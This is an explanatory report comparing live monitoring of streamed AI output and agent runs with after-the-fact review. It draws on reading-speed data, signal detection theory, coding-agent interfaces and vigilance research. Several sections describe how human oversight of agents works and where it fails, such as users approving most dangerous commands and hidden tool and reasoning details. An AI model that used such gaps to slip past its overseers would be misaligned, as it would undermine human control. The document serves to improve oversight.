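# Watching AI Output as It Is Generated Versus Reviewing It When Finished

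## How AI output reaches the screen, and two ways to check it

Chatbots, coding assistants and other programs built on large language models usually stream their output, which means they display it piece by piece as it is generated. People can therefore check for mistakes either during generation or afterward. Monitoring means watching output or actions while the system produces them, with the option to step in. Review means checking the finished output (the complete text, code change or task result), which can be read in any order. The same person can do both.

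No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people catch more errors by watching AI output as it streams or by reviewing the finished text. A direct test would show people the same planted errors in one form or the other and count how many they catch. The available evidence comes from studies that make related comparisons, some measuring errors found and others measuring confidence, preference or time.

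### Why text arrives piece by piece

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model first processes the user's whole prompt in parallel. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. *TokenFlow* (2025), a paper on serving such models to many users at once, notes that this second phase is inherently sequential. The model cannot compute the hundredth token before it has the ninety-ninth. It also doesn't go back to change earlier tokens. If the second sentence contains a wrong figure, the figure stays on the screen and becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it.

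The server can send each token to the user's device as soon as the model generates it, and the interface adds it to the end of the text. Wu and Masson (2026), in *AInimation*, a paper on alternative ways of revealing an answer, call the resulting word-by-word animation a "happy accident" of the technology. Companies have a good reason to keep it, though. Without streaming, users would often wait tens of seconds in front of an empty reply, according to *Andes* (2024), which describes a scheduling system for streamed text. *Andes* divides the user's time into an initial wait for the first token and a reading phase, when text has to arrive at least as fast as the person reads. Streaming shortens the initial wait but not the total generation time. It also lets users interrupt or rephrase their request based on a partial answer, as Xiao and Yang (2025) note in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*.

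The way AI output appears on the screen was not designed to help people check it. Wu and Masson compare the streaming animation to a progress bar and find little evidence that it helps users make sense of the response. They object that streaming forces people to read linearly. A reader can reread what is already on the screen but cannot look ahead to the conclusion and test the opening against it.

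Models that reason at length before answering bring back much of the wait. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives the delay before the first token of the answer for an OpenAI model released in September 2026 and since superseded. The delay was about 3 seconds at the lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at the highest. At the highest setting, the answer then took seconds to appear.

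Some language models, called diffusion models, don't write from left to right. Developers train them by gradually corrupting text with noise and teaching the model to reverse the damage step by step. To generate text, the model starts from noise and refines it over several passes, updating all positions at once in each pass (*Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). More passes tend to give better text but take longer. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) traces these models from small research prototypes to commercial systems within two years. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) presents an open-weight model that refines blocks of 256 tokens, so a 600-word answer would need four blocks.

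On screen, such a model would show what Wu and Masson describe as a random sequence of words and characters that settles into coherent sentences. In ordinary streaming, a wrong word is part of the answer once it appears, but a diffusion model may replace it on the next pass. A person monitoring a half-refined passage may therefore be objecting to something the model was about to change.

### Stream speed and reading speed

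Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about 4 words a second, according to a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants (Brysbaert, 2019, *How many words do we read per minute?*). Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute.

AI output streams much faster than people read. Xiao and Yang put the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as delivered to software developers in 2025, at about 60 tokens or 45 words a second. At that speed, a 600-word answer is complete in 600 ÷ 45 ≈ 13 seconds. Someone who starts reading at the first word, at 4 words a second, will have read about 53 words by then, or 9% of the answer. They read the other 91% after the answer is finished.

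The share of an answer that a person can read during generation is the reading speed divided by the stream speed, here 4 ÷ 45, regardless of the answer's length.

The leading models of autumn 2026 stream at about the same pace as GPT-4o did. Artificial Analysis lists 45 to 49 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the effort setting, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 55 to 69 for that Anthropic model, which now has a successor. Text may stream onto the screen somewhat faster than this, because Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines output speed as tokens divided by the total request time, including the wait for the first token. Smaller models and special hardware are much faster. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 350 tokens a second for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite before its launch in July. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 for GPT-5.6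 Sol on Cerebras chips, and DiffusionGemma reaches about 1,500 on a single Nvidia H100.

| Model | Source of the speed | Tokens per second | Time for 600 words | Words read meanwhile, at 4 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Artificial Analysis | 45–49 | 16–18 s | 65–71 (11–12%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis | 55–69 | 12–15 s | 46–58 (8–10%) |
| GPT-4o | Xiao and Yang | 60 | 13 s | 53 (9%) |
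| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Artificial Analysis | 350 | 2.3 s | 9 (1.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | OpenAI | up to 750 | 1.1 s | 4 (0.7%) |
| DiffusionGemma | *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* | about 1,500 | 0.5 s | 2 (0.4%) |

*Times and word counts assume 0.75 words per token and leave out the wait before the first token.*

These figures probably overstate how fast someone can check for errors, since 4 words a second is the pace of ordinary reading. Brysbaert reviews older tests that come closer to checking, in which students read short paragraphs against the clock and marked the one word in each that did not fit. They read about 309 words a minute on easy, primary-school texts. On two tests with college-level texts, the averages were 212 words a minute and 130 to 154. The psychologist Tinker objected that the harder tests made people trade speed against accuracy, which suggests that readers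 tended to miss the misfit word at their normal pace. At 150 words a minute, a checker would get through 33 words of the 600-word answer before the GPT-4o stream ended.

To keep up with output of 45 words a second, a person would have to read 2,700 words a minute. Brysbaert cites a review by Rayner and colleagues on why reading even 1,000 words a minute is impossible without a severe loss of understanding. People who follow the text as it appears at that speed are at best scanning it.

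Some products have narrowed the gap on purpose. *Eloquent* (2024), a paper on sending tokens over unreliable networks, describes Google's Bard chatbot as holding text in a buffer on the user's side and releasing it at about reading speed. Slower text can also suit the reader, at least for hard material. In a study by Xiao and Yang, people chose a lower stream speed for a passage on economics than for a bedtime story. But a pace that feels comfortable may still be too fast for checking accuracy.

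### Four comparisons

Studies relevant to watching versus reviewing make at least four different comparisons, and a result from one does not necessarily apply to another.

- The same text, streamed or shown at once. The words are identical and only the display differs, so any effect must come from the pace or the order of reading. If the stream is much faster than the reader, the two groups spend most of their time doing the same thing.
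- A long task checked midway or only at the end. The midway check is often a checkpoint, a planned pause at which the user confirms the work so far before the system continues. A correction at that point changes everything the system does afterwards, so the two groups end up with different output. The group with checkpoints may get better results without having noticed more errors.
- An agent watched live or judged from its trace. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as editing files or operating a web browser, and its trace is the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasoning. The live observer sees each step at the agent's pace and can interfere. Someone with the trace can search it, skip and reread, and may already know how the task turned out.
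- Review by someone who did or did not watch. Both people check the same finished output, and the difference lies in what they bring to it. Having watched, a reviewer may know which step looked shaky. The same reviewer may also be tired, or already persuaded.

It is easy to treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. Suppose a software team ships fewer bugs when programmers approve a written plan before the agent starts coding. That is evidence for a checkpoint, but it doesn't show whether programmers should watch the code as it is generated, or whether those who watch would review it better.

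### Catching more errors and telling right from wrong

Counting only the errors that people catch can mislead, because a reader can catch more errors just by flagging more passages. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, addresses this by counting both hits (wrong passages that the reader flags) and false alarms (correct passages that the reader flags).

Take two readers who each check the same 20 passages, of which 10 are wrong. Reader A flags 7 of the wrong passages and 2 of the correct ones. Reader B flags 9 of the wrong passages and 6 of the correct ones. The theory turns these counts into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells wrong output from right output. The criterion, written c, is how ready the person is to call something wrong, whatever their sensitivity. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

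d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. A proportion of one half gives z = 0, larger proportions give positive values and smaller ones negative values.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 7/10 = 0.7 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| False-alarm rate F | 2/10 = 0.2 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | 0.25 |
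| Sensitivity d′ | 0.52 + 0.84 ≈ 1.4 | 1.28 − 0.25 ≈ 1.0 |
| Criterion c | ≈ 0.2 | ≈ −0.8 |

Reader B catches more errors and discriminates less well. The negative criterion shows where the extra hits come from: B is much readier to flag. (With only 20 passages this is an illustration and not a finding. The standard error of each d′ is above 0.6, so a gap of 0.4 could easily be chance.)

Whether A or B is the better checker depends on how much harm a missed error does and how common errors are. If 50 passages in 1,000 are wrong and both readers keep their rates, A finds 35 errors and raises 190 false alarms, while B finds 45 and raises 570. For a drug dosage, finding ten more errors may justify 380 more false alarms. For a routine summary, probably nobody would tolerate that many false alarms for long.

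A change of display could affect either sensitivity or people's willingness to object. A smooth, confident-looking stream might make people less inclined to object to anything. Hits and false alarms would then both fall, while sensitivity could stay the same. If an experiment planted errors in every passage and reported only how many of them people caught, readers could not distinguish this reluctance from a real loss of discernment.

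### Noticing an error, stopping it and repairing it

Sensitivity is only about noticing errors. Stopping an error before it does harm also depends on when someone notices it, and the work needed to fix it depends on what the system has already built on it.

For a chat answer, the timing of the check hardly matters. If the 600-word answer has an error at word 40, a person reading 4 words a second reaches it after 10 seconds, when the model has already written 450 words. Stopping the model then saves only the last 150 words, or about 3 seconds. The reader could just as well let the answer finish and then ask for a correction.

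Agents give an observer more time to intervene. On the tasks in Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 3 minutes per task at its lowest effort setting and 19 at its highest. Suppose an agent has to merge two customer databases in 40 steps, and at step 3 it reads 03/04 as the 4th of March when it means the 3rd of April. An observer who notices and halts the agent before it writes anything prevents the damage. An equally skilled observer who notices a moment later, after the agent has started writing, has records to fix. A reviewer who finds the error after step 40 may have to trace the wrong date through every later step, or, if there is a backup, may simply restore the old data and run the task again. If the agent has already emailed the customers, the damage can't be fully repaired.

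Watching step 3 helps only if the mistake is visible there. Both readings of 03/04 are valid dates, and the merged table may well pass its automatic tests. An error that leaves the output looking right and passes the available checks is a silent defect, and an observer can watch it happen without seeing anything wrong. False alarms during monitoring also interrupt sound runs. If Reader B controlled the stop button and kept the same habits, they would halt six sound runs out of ten.

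## What interfaces show while output is being produced

An observer can catch a mistake, such as a wrong date at step 3, only if the interface shows that step. Products differ in how much of a run they show and in what a user can do about a mistake before the run ends.

### Chat

In a chat window, the user sees the answer stream in and can stop it with a button. Some prototypes, such as Wu and Masson's, instead animate the transition from prompt to answer. Chat products usually show less of the reasoning that comes before the answer, often just a short summary or a line that the user can expand. Once the answer is complete, the user can reread it, ask for a correction, or edit the prompt and generate a new answer. The user has little need for undo, because the text hasn't changed anything outside the window.

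What the interface shows matters more when a chat assistant can act, for example by sending an email. A product can ask the user to approve each action first. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most Claude apps would no longer ask for this approval by default in new sessions on several subscription plans. An automated check now reviews the actions instead and blocks the risky ones.

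### One code edit, from stream to review screen

Code editors and coding agents usually show a change as a diff, which lists the lines added to and removed from a file. In a streamed diff, the lines appear as the model writes them.

Suppose a shop keeps its prices in pounds. A programmer asks for order totals in euros, and adds that the program should use yesterday's exchange rate if the rate service is down. The agent starts with this edit, where a minus marks a removed line and a plus an added one:

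```diff
  def order_total(order):
-     return sum(item.price for item in order.items)
+     usd_rate = fetch_rate("GBP", "EUR")
+     total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
+     return round(total * usd_rate, 2)
```

As soon as the first new line appears, the programmer can see that `usd_rate` is a bad name for a pound-to-euro rate. They can stop the agent there or mention it later, and renaming the variable takes about the same effort either way.

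The missing fallback is harder to judge. These lines don't handle a failure of the rate service, but the agent may still do so inside `fetch_rate`, in another file, or in the code that calls `order_total`. A programmer who objects now risks a false alarm, and can only be sure the fallback is missing once the agent has finished.

| Moment | What the programmer can judge | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
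| First new line appears | The variable has the wrong name | Whether the rest of the function is right |
| Function is complete | The conversion and rounding are correct | Whether the fallback will come in another file |
| Agent has finished | There is no fallback anywhere | Whether other code still expects pounds |
| Programmer searches the rest of the code | The tax report also uses `order_total` and now gets euros | |

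When generation ends, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, prompts the programmer to review all changes, according to its documentation as of November 2025. Added and deleted lines have different colors, and the programmer can accept or reject changes by file or by line.

These buttons don't fit the errors in the example well. Rejecting only the line with the bad name would break the function, because the last line uses that variable. The missing fallback has no line to reject, so the programmer has to think of it and ask for it in words. The tax report doesn't appear in the diff if the agent never edited it.

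Reviewers can also run finished code. GitHub describes an app for its Copilot agent that puts the diff, a terminal and a web preview side by side for this purpose. But a test run would expose the missing fallback only if someone switched off the rate service first.

Some makers say streaming code helps people catch errors. Bloom, a tool for building apps with an AI agent, began showing code line by line in January 2026. Its announcement, *Watch the Agent Write Code in Real Time* (2026), claims that users can now "catch problems earlier" because they can stop the agent when something looks wrong, but it gives no data. In the example, the claim is plausible for the variable name but doubtful for the fallback.

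### Review panes that update live

Several products now show the diff in a separate pane that updates as the agent works. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained one in September 2026. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026), it opens beside the conversation and shows uncommitted changes, which are not yet recorded in the project's version history. The panel in Warp's *Code review* updates whenever the user or an agent saves a file.

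Tidewave, another coding tool, also keeps track of what the programmer has read. Tidewave's *Designing code review for human-agent collaboration* explains that when the tool's makers reviewed a finished feature and asked for modifications, the agent would mix the new changes with the old ones, so they had to reread everything. In Tidewave, the programmer marks each section of the diff as reviewed, and later changes appear as a new diff on top of it. The programmer can also comment on a line and send the comment immediately or when the agent finishes its turn (everything it does in response to one prompt). OpenAI's app for its coding agent, Codex, offers a simpler remedy by letting the user limit the review pane to the changes from the last turn.

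A live pane lets a programmer monitor an agent and review its output at the same time. The programmer can redirect the agent while it works and can read the finished sections in any order, since they stay on the screen. Tidewave's makers say they often review code this way on short and medium tasks.

However, a later edit can break a section already marked as read. A programmer might read the new `order_total`, assume that `fetch_rate` will contain the fallback, and mark the section as reviewed. If the agent then writes `fetch_rate` without the fallback, `order_total` is wrong, but the pane still shows it as done and shows only `fetch_rate` as new. Tidewave's makers report no test of whether the marks help people find more errors or just save them rereading.

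### What coding agents show and hide

Claude Code runs in a terminal and lists the agent's messages, edits and tool calls as they happen, though not all in full. Anthropic says that tool results stay collapsed until the user clicks on them, and that an optional quieter view shows only the last prompt, a one-line summary of tool calls and the final response. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, calls to outside services shrink to a line such as "Called slack 3 times". Pressing Ctrl+O opens a transcript with the details. Snowflake's coding agent similarly defaults to a compact mode that summarizes operations, according to Snowflake's *CoCo CLI keyboard shortcuts*.

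Claude Code normally scrolls along with the newest output. If the user scrolls up to reread something, the view stays there and Claude Code counts the new messages arriving below. The user can therefore read carefully during a run, but can't watch the latest steps at the same time.

Hiding detail has caused disputes. In February 2026 The Register reported that Claude Code had replaced the names of the files it read with lines such as "Read 3 files". Briefly's summary of that article, *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, reports that developers wanted the names for security checks and to see whether the agent was working from the right material. It also reports that Anthropic's lead for Claude Code defended the change as a simplification that lets users concentrate on diffs and command output.

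In an online thread that beardyw (2026) opened about the article, one commenter wrote that people watch in order to catch the agent before it makes a mess, for instance when it misunderstands a request and starts reading the entire codebase. Another user told Boris Cherny of Anthropic (bcherny) that seeing the file names had often helped them know when to interrupt and add context. Cherny replied that Anthropic had changed the verbose mode to show full file paths again. These accounts come from people who care enough to post, and they don't measure how many errors file names help people catch. But they describe an error that people can see early. An agent reading the wrong files has probably misunderstood the task, and the finished diff may not reveal why.

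Claude Code has also stopped showing the model's reasoning by default. bcherny points to a setting that restores summaries of it. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, where some developers complained about the hidden reasoning and said they felt pushed out of the programming process.

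Cursor users have raised similar complaints. In *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a forum thread about a version from around the start of 2026, a reply confirms that Cursor showed a file's name while the agent was reading it and then removed the name, so only someone watching live could see which file it was. *Diff-iculty seeing what's changing* objects that Cursor's diffs arrive collapsed, so following the agent live means clicking each one open.

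### Stopping, redirecting and undoing

In Claude Code, the Esc key interrupts the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. Pressing it twice lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point.

Users can also redirect the agent without stopping it. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a message typed while the agent is running tool calls waits until those calls finish, then reaches the model within the same turn. A message such as "leave the customer table alone" could therefore arrive only after a command has changed the table. Pressing Esc is safer in that case. Another key sends a waiting message at once, but it may move the running command to the background, where it continues to run.

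Codex has comparable controls. In its terminal version, pressing Tab queues follow-up text for the next turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a user can redirect the agent during a turn, or fork the session and have the agent try two approaches to compare later. Vaughan considers frequent redirecting a sign that the original prompt left too much unspecified.

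Claude Code also has a feature called "You should know", in which a second AI, a side agent, rereads the conversation from time to time during a long task. It looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a tradeoff the main agent made without mentioning it, and puts a short note about it above the input box. The feature is off by default, and the side agent can't open files or run commands.

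### Who approves the agent's actions

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. Users can now choose between several arrangements, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out:

- In manual mode, the user approves most edits, commands and network access one at a time.
- In accept-edits mode, the agent changes files freely, and the user reviews the changes afterwards.
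- In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. This is a checkpoint.
- In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and is now the default for interactive sessions on all plans.

Anthropic justifies the switch with usage data and an experiment. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many click through without reading, but they reject 39% of plans. A plan may give people more to judge than a single command. Users may also reject a plan that has no errors because they want something else.

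In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands when the prompts keep coming. It doesn't show that they would miss as much if they watched a run without having to click, or reviewed it afterwards. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, where a bad command could not hurt their own projects. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the classifier being better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and how much from it being more willing to block commands in general.

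An approval means little if the user can't see what they are approving. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records a fix that stops users from approving an action in Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions when they can't read it in full, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too short.

Approving actions one at a time also doesn't suit some users. In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a programmer asks for a proper review of Codex's changes before the agent applies them to the files.

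### Agents that operate a browser or desktop

Computer-use agents work by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. An observer can watch pages open and forms fill up, and some products show this on a split screen next to the agent's messages. Someone who checks afterwards has the final page and perhaps a trace, but usually no diff-style list of every change the agent made across several websites.

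The user can typically stop the agent or take over the mouse. How easily the user can undo an action depends on the website. Deleting a draft is easy, but canceling an order may require a phone call. The moment before a click therefore matters more than it does in a code editor, where version control keeps the old files.

Researchers have built interfaces that involve the user earlier, and *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) mentions two. In Magentic-UI, a person and an agent plan the task together and share the work. ResearStudio streams a research agent's plan and actions to a live page where the user can intervene.

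### Research designs that make a run easier to follow

AgentGUI is an interface for people who run several agents at once. Each agent has a desk in a pixel-art office. An activity feed separates reasoning, text, tool requests and tool results as they arrive, and another view shows how long the agent spent on each part of the task. A message from the user interrupts the current turn and redirects the agent.

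Zhao and colleagues tested how well AgentGUI helps people find information in recorded runs. Eight participants each looked at one run in AgentGUI and another in an existing dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions per run about what the agent had done, how long it took, which files it produced and where it ran into trouble. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one score of 50% on the dashboard contributed to the gap. The quiz included hints about where to look. With so few participants, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The study tested only lookup in finished runs, and Zhao and colleagues leave experiments with live human steering to future work.

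In one test, another model acted as a manager to steer an agent. When the agent stopped with work missing, the manager audited its files and told it what to fix. For one small model, the share of completed tasks rose from 44% to 78% over 50 runs. The scoring program only checked whether the required files existed, so it would have missed errors inside them.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching chart. Each action appears as a node while the agent works, and failed actions are red. The user can go back to any earlier node, give a new instruction and continue from there. The original run stays visible as a separate branch, and the agent keeps everything it did before the fork.

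One participant forked a run after an agent had built a meal-suggestion web app in a style they didn't like. They went back to just before the coding began and told the agent to agree on the design first. The fork kept the earlier discussion of features, so they didn't have to start over. The participant had found the problem in the finished app and used the trace to correct it, which suggests that a good record can make problems found late easier to fix.

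In a controlled study, 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded traces, five shown in VibeTrace and five as ordinary terminal logs. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Participants got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. This study comes closer to measuring error detection than the AgentGUI study, since some questions were about locating errors. But the participants knew what to look for, chose from given answers and saw no live runs, so the study shows only that the chart works better than the log for reviewing recorded runs.

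The red nodes mark only commands that failed, so a silent defect such as the misread date would look like any other node.

Yan and colleagues also interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents before building VibeTrace. Most reviewed a run after it ended, and some watched the intermediate steps of ambiguous or risky tasks. Eight expert users who later tried VibeTrace on two coding tasks typically consulted the trace when they had a particular question, rather than following it continuously.

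Codellaborator is an experimental programming assistant that offers help without being asked. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) used it in *Assistance or Disruption* to study how an agent can signal what it is doing. The agent has its own cursor and text caret, which move around the code editor and show where it is working. It can also start a conversation attached to a particular place in the code.

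All 18 participants tried three versions: one that only answered requests, one that also offered help on its own, and the full version with the cursor and the attached conversations. Unrequested help reduced the time people needed to understand the assistant's responses, but it disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. The full version reduced the disruption and improved awareness, but it added the cursor and the attached conversations together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

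Knowing where an agent is working helps people monitor it, since they can hardly check an edit without knowing which function the agent is changing. The study didn't measure whether participants caught more errors. Some participants felt they understood the code less well when the assistant took the initiative, and worried about maintaining it later.

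## Earlier research on paced reading, inspection and supervision

Decades before chatbots, psychologists studied people who read text at a pace set by a machine, watched displays for rare signals, or supervised automated equipment. These tasks were much like monitoring AI output, though the material was usually simpler. This research generally predicts that people who monitor output as it is generated will miss errors they could catch in review. But several of the effects depend on conditions that a chat window doesn't impose, such as words that disappear or monitoring sessions that last for hours.

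### Text that fills the screen at a set speed

Tombaugh, Arkin and Dillon (1985), in *The effect of VDU text-presentation rate on reading comprehension and reading speed*, tested how fast text should appear on a computer terminal. In four conditions, the text filled the screen one character at a time, at 15, 30, 120 or 960 characters a second. In a fifth, it appeared all at once. Comprehension was highest at 30 characters a second and when the text appeared all at once.

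A thesis from the same year, *The effect of V.D.U. text-presentation rate on reading speed and comprehension* (1985), apparently covers the same experiment and adds some detail. Ninety psychology students each took a modified version of a standard reading test at one speed, and comprehension was lowest at the slowest and fastest speeds. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) convert the speeds into words by counting six characters per word, including the space.

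| Characters per second | Words per minute | Time for 600 words | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 4 min | Low |
| 30 | 300 | 2 min | High |
| 120 | 1,200 | 30 s | In between |
| 960 | 9,600 | 4 s | Low |
| All at once | – | 0 s | High |

At 15 characters a second, text arrives more slowly than most people read, and the students took longer to finish. At 30, it stays slightly ahead of an average reader. The low score at 960 is harder to explain, because a 600-word text is complete in 4 seconds at that speed. These students did nearly all their reading with the full text in front of them, like the students who got it at once. If the difference is real, the fast display must have changed how they read afterwards. The thesis discusses hurried or incomplete reading as one possible influence. But with 90 students in five groups, each group had only about 18, and one could easily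 have scored lower by chance.

Most of today's streams run at speeds this experiment did not test. GPT-4o's 45 words a second, or about 270 characters, falls between the two fastest speeds tested, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at roughly 1,600 characters a second, is faster than all of them. The experiment gives some support both to slowing a stream down to reading speed and to showing the whole text at once, but no reason to prefer one to the other. It also measured comprehension rather than how well readers catch errors, and a reader can understand a sentence perfectly without noticing that the date in it is wrong.

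### Reading without looking back

Readers' eyes jump back to earlier words about 10 to 15 percent of the time. Schotter, Tran and Rayner (2014), in *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)*, tested what happens when these jumps are useless. Forty students read sentences on a screen. In some sentences, each word's letters turned into x's as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it, so the students could read each word only once.

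The students understood the masked sentences less well than the normal ones. According to *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once*, a university news article about the study by Mikulak, comprehension fell by a similar amount for straightforward and ambiguous sentences. With normal sentences, comprehension was about the same whether or not the students looked back, probably because they looked back only when they had failed to understand something, and rereading then helped them understand it.

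In *The Importance of Reading Naturally* (2016), Metzner, von der Malsburg and colleagues came closer to testing error detection. They asked 72 students in Germany to judge whether short German passages were well formed. Some passages had an article of the wrong grammatical gender, and others had an adjective that made no sense with its noun, as in "the inquisitive farm". A computer showed 24 of the students one word at a time in the same spot. The other 48 saw whole sentences and read freely.

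The word-by-word group had plenty of time, since a new word came every 0.6 seconds, or 100 words a minute, less than half the normal reading speed. The free readers still made better judgments. In Metzner and colleagues' statistical model, the free readers' odds of being right were nearly three times as high, roughly the difference between 80% and 92% correct. Their advantage was about the same for sound and flawed sentences, so they were better at telling the two apart and weren't just flagging more sentences.

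Excessive speed can't explain this loss. With the word-by-word display, readers could not linger on a word, skip one, glance ahead or look back, and losing the ability to look back seems to have mattered most. The free readers did better only in the trials where their eyes jumped back after meeting the error. However, people also look back because they have already noticed something odd, so jumping back may be partly a result of detection rather than its cause. The link between looking back and detection was also weaker for the nonsensical adjectives than for the wrong articles, and a false claim in an AI answer is more like a nonsensical adjective.

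Another experiment found no benefit from going back. Paape and Vasishth (2022), in *Conscious rereading is confirmatory*, had people read short passages one chunk at a time, pressing a key for the next chunk. Some passages contradicted themselves. In one, a dog called Rover barks at passing animals, and the next sentence calls him the most alert kitten in the neighborhood. Two groups of 100 people could press another key to go back, and a third group of 100 could only go forward. All three groups afterwards said whether each passage was acceptable.

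| Group | Contradictory passages not accepted | Consistent passages not accepted | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could go back, first group | 51% | 12% | 1.2 |
| Could go back, second group | 48% | 8% | 1.4 |
| Could only go forward | 48% | 11% | 1.2 |

*Calculated from the acceptance rates in Paape and Vasishth, counting every passage that a reader did not accept as flagged.*

All three groups missed about half the contradictions. The people who could go back did so on about 30% of the contradictory passages and rated rereading as very helpful. Paape and Vasishth suggest that deliberate rereading mostly confirms what the reader already thinks. When a sentence was grammatical but had a misleading structure, people who went back were less likely to accept it.

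The two results are compatible. Eyes jump back automatically within a fraction of a second, but pressing a key to reread takes a decision, and a reader who hasn't noticed a contradiction has no reason to press it. All of Paape and Vasishth's readers also set their own pace, while Metzner and colleagues' word-by-word readers did not, so control over the pace may matter as much as the chance to reread. Readers can miss contradictions even in a finished text, and even when the two halves are one sentence apart.

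According to *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading* (2018), earlier studies found that tasks such as proofreading can change how long readers look at words, how many they skip and how often they look back. If streaming keeps people from reading freely, it may therefore hinder those reading for information and those checking for errors to different degrees.

Ordinary streaming limits readers less than these experiments did, because earlier words stay on the screen. At 45 words a second, though, spending 5 seconds rereading a sentence puts a reader another 225 words behind, so people who try to keep up may decide not to reread. People who read at their own pace lose almost nothing. Some agent interfaces are closer to the masked sentences because they remove information after showing it. For instance, a web page disappears when a computer-use agent leaves it, and Cursor removes the name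 of a file that the agent has just read.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched for German submarines by radar missed more and more signals as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a plain white background in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report its occasional double jumps.

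The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter for designers of military systems, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found the same decline, known as the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can start within the first few minutes.

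The effect extends beyond pointers and flashes. In a study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people monitored a simulated air traffic display with 16 groups of letters and numbers. Ten times every half hour, one of the groups changed in a specified way. The participants took longer to notice these changes as the two-hour session went on.

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what declines when people monitor for long periods. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review three explanations: observers may lose sensitivity to signals, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them, or stop looking for a while.

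An experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman shows why the answer could depend on the task. Participants listened for rare signals among sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. For some, the signal was a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and they could judge each burst by itself. For others, it was a tone slightly louder than the usual one, so they had to remember how loud the usual one was. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms both fell in every group, which suggests that participants became less willing to report a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other sounds, fell only in the group that had to compare tones from memory at the faster rate.

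A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate also discuss, covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. More recent work has questioned such findings on technical grounds. Participants in vigilance experiments often raise hardly any false alarms even at the start. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on these methods, explains that if false alarms are already close to zero, they can't fall any further, so a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues report that some recent studies find a stricter criterion and lapses of attention, but no reliable loss of sensitivity.

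Parasuraman's harder task seems more relevant to monitoring an agent, because an observer who checks whether a step fits the request usually has to remember the request, which has scrolled off the screen. Fast output makes monitoring harder. The National Academies chapter concludes that people detect signals less accurately and more slowly when the surrounding events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same.

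How long the signal lasts also matters. In a 1971 review, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over a watch if the signals stay visible. A wrong figure in a streamed answer stays on the screen until someone reads it, but an agent's click on the wrong button is more like the double jump of Mackworth's pointer, which was over in a moment.

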